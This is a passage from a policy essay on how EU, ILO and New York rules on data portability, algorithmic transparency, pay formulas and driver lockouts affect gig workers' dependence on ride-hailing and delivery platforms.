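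Article 5(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let businesses, free of charge, direct customers they met through the platform to offers outside it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers' freedom to do this. Article 6(10) gives businesses access to data about their own customers, if the customers consent. A seller with a customer list loses less by leaving, but no known study has measured how much these rules have reduced sellers' dependence. The Commission's first list of gatekeepers did not include any ride-hailing company.

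### Taking a rating to another app

Drivers and couriers have a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Article 9(6) gives people who work through a platform, whether employed or self-employed, the right to take their work data with them, including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if the worker asks, send the data directly to another company.

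The driver in the earlier example stays put because moving to a better-paying rival would cost her $400 and gain her only $240 over twelve weeks. If half of that cost comes from rebuilding her rating, and the new app accepts her old one, switching costs her $200 and leaves her $40 better off. The other $200 might come from losing a bonus tier or a half-finished Quest, which she can't take with her.

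The directive requires the old platform to send the data, but the new app does not have to display her rating or use it to allocate work. An app trying to attract experienced workers has a reason to do both, but one that already has plenty of workers may do neither.

There is little evidence on how much an imported rating helps a newcomer. In Gu and Zhu's trial, clients who had more reason to trust freelancers were more likely to hire the good ones, which suggests that a record helps where clients choose whom to hire, though those freelancers were already on the marketplace. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) cites research by Wood and colleagues which found that rating systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers, so someone with a poor record may prefer to start again without it. A rating probably matters less to a ride-hailing driver, because the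 software picks her passengers.

Portability could also hurt some of the workers it is meant to help. The company behind a new app could ask every applicant for her full record and assume that anyone who refused had a bad one. If the record showed that a driver had accepted nearly every trip for two years, the company might guess that she had few alternatives and offer her lower pay from the start.

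Most European workers cannot use the right yet. A directive generally binds a private company only once a country has written it into national law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The Commission has urged governments to act quickly (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026) and must review the directive by December 2029. Until more countries have working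 laws, there will be little evidence of whether the right helps workers.

### What workers can find out

A driver who does not know how an app sets her pay cannot easily judge whether another app would treat her better. Under Article 9 of the directive, a platform must tell workers the main parameters its automated systems use, how much each one matters, and how a worker's own data and behaviour affect the decisions. It must do so by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions.

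That would tell a courier that her acceptance record affects her offers, but it might not tell her or a researcher whether the software earns a credit for keeping her on the platform, or how many weeks ahead it counts profit. The directive doesn't list targets or horizons among the things platforms must disclose about these systems, though a court might treat a retention credit as a main parameter. Article 21 is more promising for detecting emergent capture, because it lets courts order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential documents.

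Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any automated decision. This works best for a single event, such as an account suspension. Wang points out that a freelancer who gradually appears in fewer searches has no single decision to challenge, and would need records showing whether the ranking changed or demand fell. People who count as business users are instead covered by an older EU regulation, which requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but lets them withhold details that would help people manipulate the rankings.

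Another provision requires platforms to let workers contact one another privately and not to monitor what they write. This could help more than the provision's modest wording suggests. The streak bonus worked partly because the first drivers to lose pay could not warn the rest. With a private channel, drivers could at least compare what happened after each took the bonus.

Governments have also considered requiring platforms to disclose their take rates. A 2024 Colorado law makes ride-hailing companies show drivers what the passenger paid. This can reveal that a company keeps half of some fares, but a company's share is a poor guide to whether a driver should leave. Suppose one app pays her $20 from a $30 fare, and another pays $18 from a $24 fare for a trip of the same length. The second app takes a smaller share, but she earns more from the first. To choose between them, she needs to know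 each app's average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting as well as driving. Article 17 of the directive comes closer to providing this. It requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives, on request, the average hours and income of people who regularly work through them.

For *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 11 policy experts and held workshops with 14 gig workers in the United States. Both groups wanted data on how platforms set pay and how much working time goes unpaid. If workers pooled their records from several apps, researchers could also estimate the workers' outside options, which they can't do from any single platform's disclosures.

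### The new international treaty

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first treaty on platform work. The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The treaty passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026).

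The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review if a platform withholds their pay or closes their account. They can also see, correct and delete their personal data. But the convention doesn't give workers the right to take their ratings to another platform, so it does less than the EU directive to make leaving easier.

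It protects pay less strongly for self-employed workers. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, where there is one, but governments need only "give consideration" to extending this to the self-employed. All workers must get clear information about their pay and any deductions. This may still not reveal the take rate if the company sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, as Uber does in Britain, because there is then no commission to deduct.

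In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) considers the Convention's coverage of self-employed workers its main advance. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, also argues that a contract calling a worker self-employed should not settle her legal status if she cannot negotiate prices or build up her own clients. On that reading, a worker's inability to develop alternatives to the platform is evidence about her legal status.

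RIPESS (2026), a network of organisations that promote the social and solidarity economy, reports that the negotiators ran out of time to finish a Recommendation with more detailed guidance. The convention comes into force a year after two countries ratify it. Wang found that none had by early November, so it cannot yet have affected anyone's dependence on platforms.

### Data about a worker's alternatives

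Article 7 of the EU directive bars platforms from processing personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, reading her private conversations, or predicting whether she will join a union. It also bars them from collecting personal data about her when she is neither working nor offering to work through a platform.

None of these bans covers predicting how little a worker would accept. A platform can still use her hours, acceptance record and response to past bonuses, and software could infer from these that she has nowhere else to go. The last ban would stop an app from tracking her on her day off, but it might not stop the app from detecting that she turns down trips when she has a rival's app open, because she is offering to work then.

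Courts already restrict some uses of such records. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The system would presumably also have penalised a rider who skipped a shift to work for a rival. But the ruling protected riders who were ill or on strike, and its reasoning would not necessarily extend to those who missed work to earn more elsewhere.

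American legislators have tried to ban personalised pay more directly. A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1264, would have barred companies from using surveillance data to set an individual's wages, but it did not pass that year. Such a ban would remove the most obvious way to profit from a driver's dependence, which is to offer her less than others for the same trip.

Even if the law requires equal pay for equal trips, an optimiser might still leave dependent drivers earning less by offering them lower-paying trips. Suppose a city has equal numbers of short trips that pay $12 an hour and long ones that pay $20. The software could send most of the long trips to drivers who might otherwise switch to Lyft, and most of the short ones to drivers who can't. Every trip would pay the legal rate, so to detect the difference a regulator would have to compare the trips each group was offered as well as the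 pay for each trip.

### The dispute over dynamic pay in Britain

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) wants to end dynamic pay. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp defines it as pay that an algorithm sets for each task and that can vary, possibly from worker to worker. The TUC argues that workers cannot plan their income, that platforms can keep testing how little people will accept, and that a union has no wage rate to negotiate. It also wants reform of employment status and a right for unions to pool workers' data.

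Sharp's report consists largely of interviews with 11 workers. One of them, Mehmet, has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years and says he is sometimes offered £6 or £7 for a journey that could once have paid £15. "If I am doing this job, I will be working with Uber," he says. He says this is because Uber has so many passengers, and recalls other platforms that came and went. His account is good evidence of dependence, but it suggests the cause is the company's size. A fixed rate would make his income steadier but would not give him another app to use.

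Platforms say variable pay matches supply with demand and rewards workers for being where customers need them. The fare models of Garg and Nazerzadeh and of Ma and colleagues provide good economic support for this argument. Under a flat rate, fewer drivers would go to a stadium just before a match ended. Uber also says its share of fares has been stable. The Oxford audit found that Uber's mean share did not change after dynamic pricing began, but its median share and the amount it kept per hour both rose.

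This case supports paying different amounts for different trips much more than it supports paying two drivers different amounts for the same trip. Personalised offers can still get extra jobs done, as in the earlier example with four drivers, but there the platform kept the whole gain. A law could require a single published rate for each trip and let that rate rise at busy times. This would meet the TUC's objection to unequal pay for the same job, but not its objection to unpredictable pay.

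The TUC's evidence does not show how much a ban would help. Its claim that dynamic pay lowered earnings relies on the Oxford audit, which could not isolate that effect. Neither source measured what drivers would lose by leaving. Predictable rates would at least make it easier for drivers to compare two apps.

### New York's pay formula and the 2024 lockouts

New York City has gone further than most places in regulating drivers' pay. Since 2019 its Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip by large ride-hailing companies, and designed the formula to cover the time drivers spend waiting. The minimum is

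P = (a × miles + b × minutes) / U

In the original version, a was 63.1 cents for a driver's expenses and b was 28.7 cents for her time. U is the utilisation rate, the share of working time that drivers across the industry spend with passengers, which the city set at 58%. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore had to pay at least $23.00.

Dividing by U makes up for unpaid waiting. If drivers are with passengers for only half their time, the minimum for the same trip rises to $26.69. A driver does fewer trips but earns more from each, so her hourly pay stays the same. The company also has a reason not to put too many drivers on the road, since more waiting makes every trip more expensive. In Fisher's model, Seattle's minimum had no such adjustment, and drivers lost income because they waited longer.

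The formula protects hourly pay only if U reflects the time drivers actually spend waiting. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, said in Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* that the companies increasingly locked drivers out of their apps in 2024, sometimes in the middle of a trip. Locked-out drivers are not recorded as waiting. This made drivers look busier on paper and let the companies avoid paying for their downtime, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*.

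The figures below are invented, apart from the 2019 rates. A hundred drivers are each available for ten hours and spend 530 hours in total with passengers, all on trips like the one above. In the second case, the companies lock drivers out for 86 hours in total that they would have spent waiting, and the drivers sit in their cars until the apps let them back in.

| | No lockouts | With lockouts |
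|---|---|---|
| Hours drivers are available | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours the apps record | 1,000 | 914 |
| Hours with passengers | 530 | 530 |
| Utilisation rate | 53% | 58% |
| Minimum pay for the trip | $25.17 | $23.00 |
| Pay per recorded hour | $26.69 | $26.69 |
| Pay per hour available | $26.69 | $24.38 |

In both cases, passengers get the same rides and the companies comply with the formula. Drivers' hourly pay has not changed on the city's measure, but they earn 9% less for the same day.

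An optimiser set to minimise pay while obeying the formula has several ways to raise U. It can match drivers with passengers more efficiently, or the company can take on fewer drivers, and the city presumably wanted both. It can also stop counting the time drivers spend waiting. The formula doesn't make this third option worse for the company than the other two, and the third may well be the cheapest.

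Nobody has shown that Uber's or Lyft's software learned this without managers' help. Software that optimized only a week ahead probably would not have, because a lockout can lose the company trips immediately, while the saving arrives only when the city next updates U, which it used to do once a year.

The companies argued that the rule's old calculation forced them to lock drivers out, and Gothamist quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying that it created perverse incentives. Desai replied that the companies were using the threat of lockouts to panic drivers into supporting weaker pay standards. Both sides could be partly right. The formula did reward lockouts, but the companies could have chosen to pay drivers for the time they spent waiting.

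### What the city changed

The commission voted on 25 June 2025 to change the rule. The change took effect on 1 August, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay (High-Volume For-Hire Vehicles)* (2025). Companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice of a lockout. Gothamist reported that no lockout may last longer than 16 hours, while amNewYork reported that companies must let drivers stay logged in after they start. Minimum pay for the 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip rose to $29.07, 5% above the 2024 level and 26% above the original one.

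Another change removed much of the reward for lockouts. The city no longer updates U automatically each year, but only "as needed", according to Transport Topics, and after public rulemaking. A company that locks drivers out this month can no longer count on a lower pay rate next year. As with the ratchet effect, there is less reason to distort results when the target doesn't automatically adjust to them.

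With U fixed, however, drivers again bear much of the cost of overrecruitment, as British drivers may have done after 2023. If the city left U at 58% while the companies recruited so many drivers that each was busy only half the time, hourly pay at the 2019 rates would fall from $26.69 to $23.00 and stay there until the city changed the rule. The old formula would have raised the pay for each trip at the next update. The commission is collecting more data on when drivers are available, which should help it notice overrecruitment.

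A second amendment took effect on 22 September 2025. In a comment on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), one driver disputed the 5% rise, saying the city had cut the rate per mile by 12%, from $1.41 to $1.24, and raised the rate per minute by only 10%. If those figures are right, drivers earn more on slow trips through Manhattan but can earn less on fast ones to the airport.

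The city's published figures cover pay and utilisation, so they do not show whether drivers have become more or less dependent. Lockouts could have had either effect. A driver locked out of Uber has a good reason to open a Lyft account, but she cannot if Lyft is not accepting new drivers. Both companies closed their New York apps to new drivers for a time in 2019, after the pay rule began. For an Uber driver who had never signed up with Lyft, this had much the same effect as living in Houston while Lyft was absent. Caldwell and Oehlsen's results suggest that such drivers respond about half as strongly to Uber's pay, so a rule that raises pay could also increase a company's power over them.

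### When a pay floor helps, and when it ties workers to one app

A pay floor can remove the profit from the streak bonus, but only if it is close to plain pay. The platform earned $10 a week from the driver on plain pay and $14 once it could pay her $4 less. If a floor limited the cut to $2, the platform would earn $12. At a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the bonus would then be worth $114 to the platform, compared with $100 from plain pay. The bonus stops being more profitable than plain pay only when the floor is within about 44 cents of plain pay. New York's minimum applies to every trip, so a company cannot pay dependent drivers less than the minimum and make up the average by paying others more.

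Many pay floors leave out waiting time. Dumesnil (2026) writes in *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* that California's covers only the time a worker spends on a job, and that the state has barely enforced it. OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* notes that unpaid time can amount to 40% of working time. At that share, a floor of $20 per active hour would guarantee only $12 per hour worked.

Dumesnil, who spent several months delivering food, wants states to base the pay floor on all the time a worker is logged in. That would close the gap, but it could also push workers towards a single app. If a courier waited an hour with two apps open, each would owe her $20 for the same hour. Each company would then have a reason to forbid her from using the other app, or to let her log in only for booked shifts. Either rule would make it harder for her to keep a second source of work. A law could avoid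 this by splitting the payment between the apps she had open, though the companies would have to share records of her hours.

Treating drivers as employees could have a similar effect. The EU directive presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees gain a minimum wage and sick pay. But a company that must pay for every hour may want to schedule those hours, and Chen and colleagues found that drivers highly value choosing their own. The directive does not require fixed shifts or forbid work for several platforms, so the effect would depend on how companies respond.

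A law that covers only some platforms can also widen the gap between a worker's present job and her alternatives. Dumesnil points out that Washington state's House Bill 2076 gave ride-hailing drivers sick leave and a right of appeal but excluded food couriers. A driver there has more to lose by leaving if her only alternative is delivering food. This gives the company more room to cut whatever the law does not protect, even though most people would call the law an improvement in her job, since nobody has made delivery work worse.

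New York's separate minimum pay rate for food couriers has raised their pay, but a city report found that it did not solve the problems of poor working conditions and apps closing couriers' accounts (Lebowitz, 2026, *'Really Precarious'*). Lebowitz (2026) also reported, in *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay*, that large apps and middlemen were undermining the minimum, including Motoclick, a third-party delivery company.

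In July 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2026) proposed rules to carry out Local Law 52, which would protect ride-hailing drivers from retaliation and void any advance agreement to give up their rights under the law. Drivers who can complain without losing their accounts have less to fear from the company, even if they have no other app to work for.
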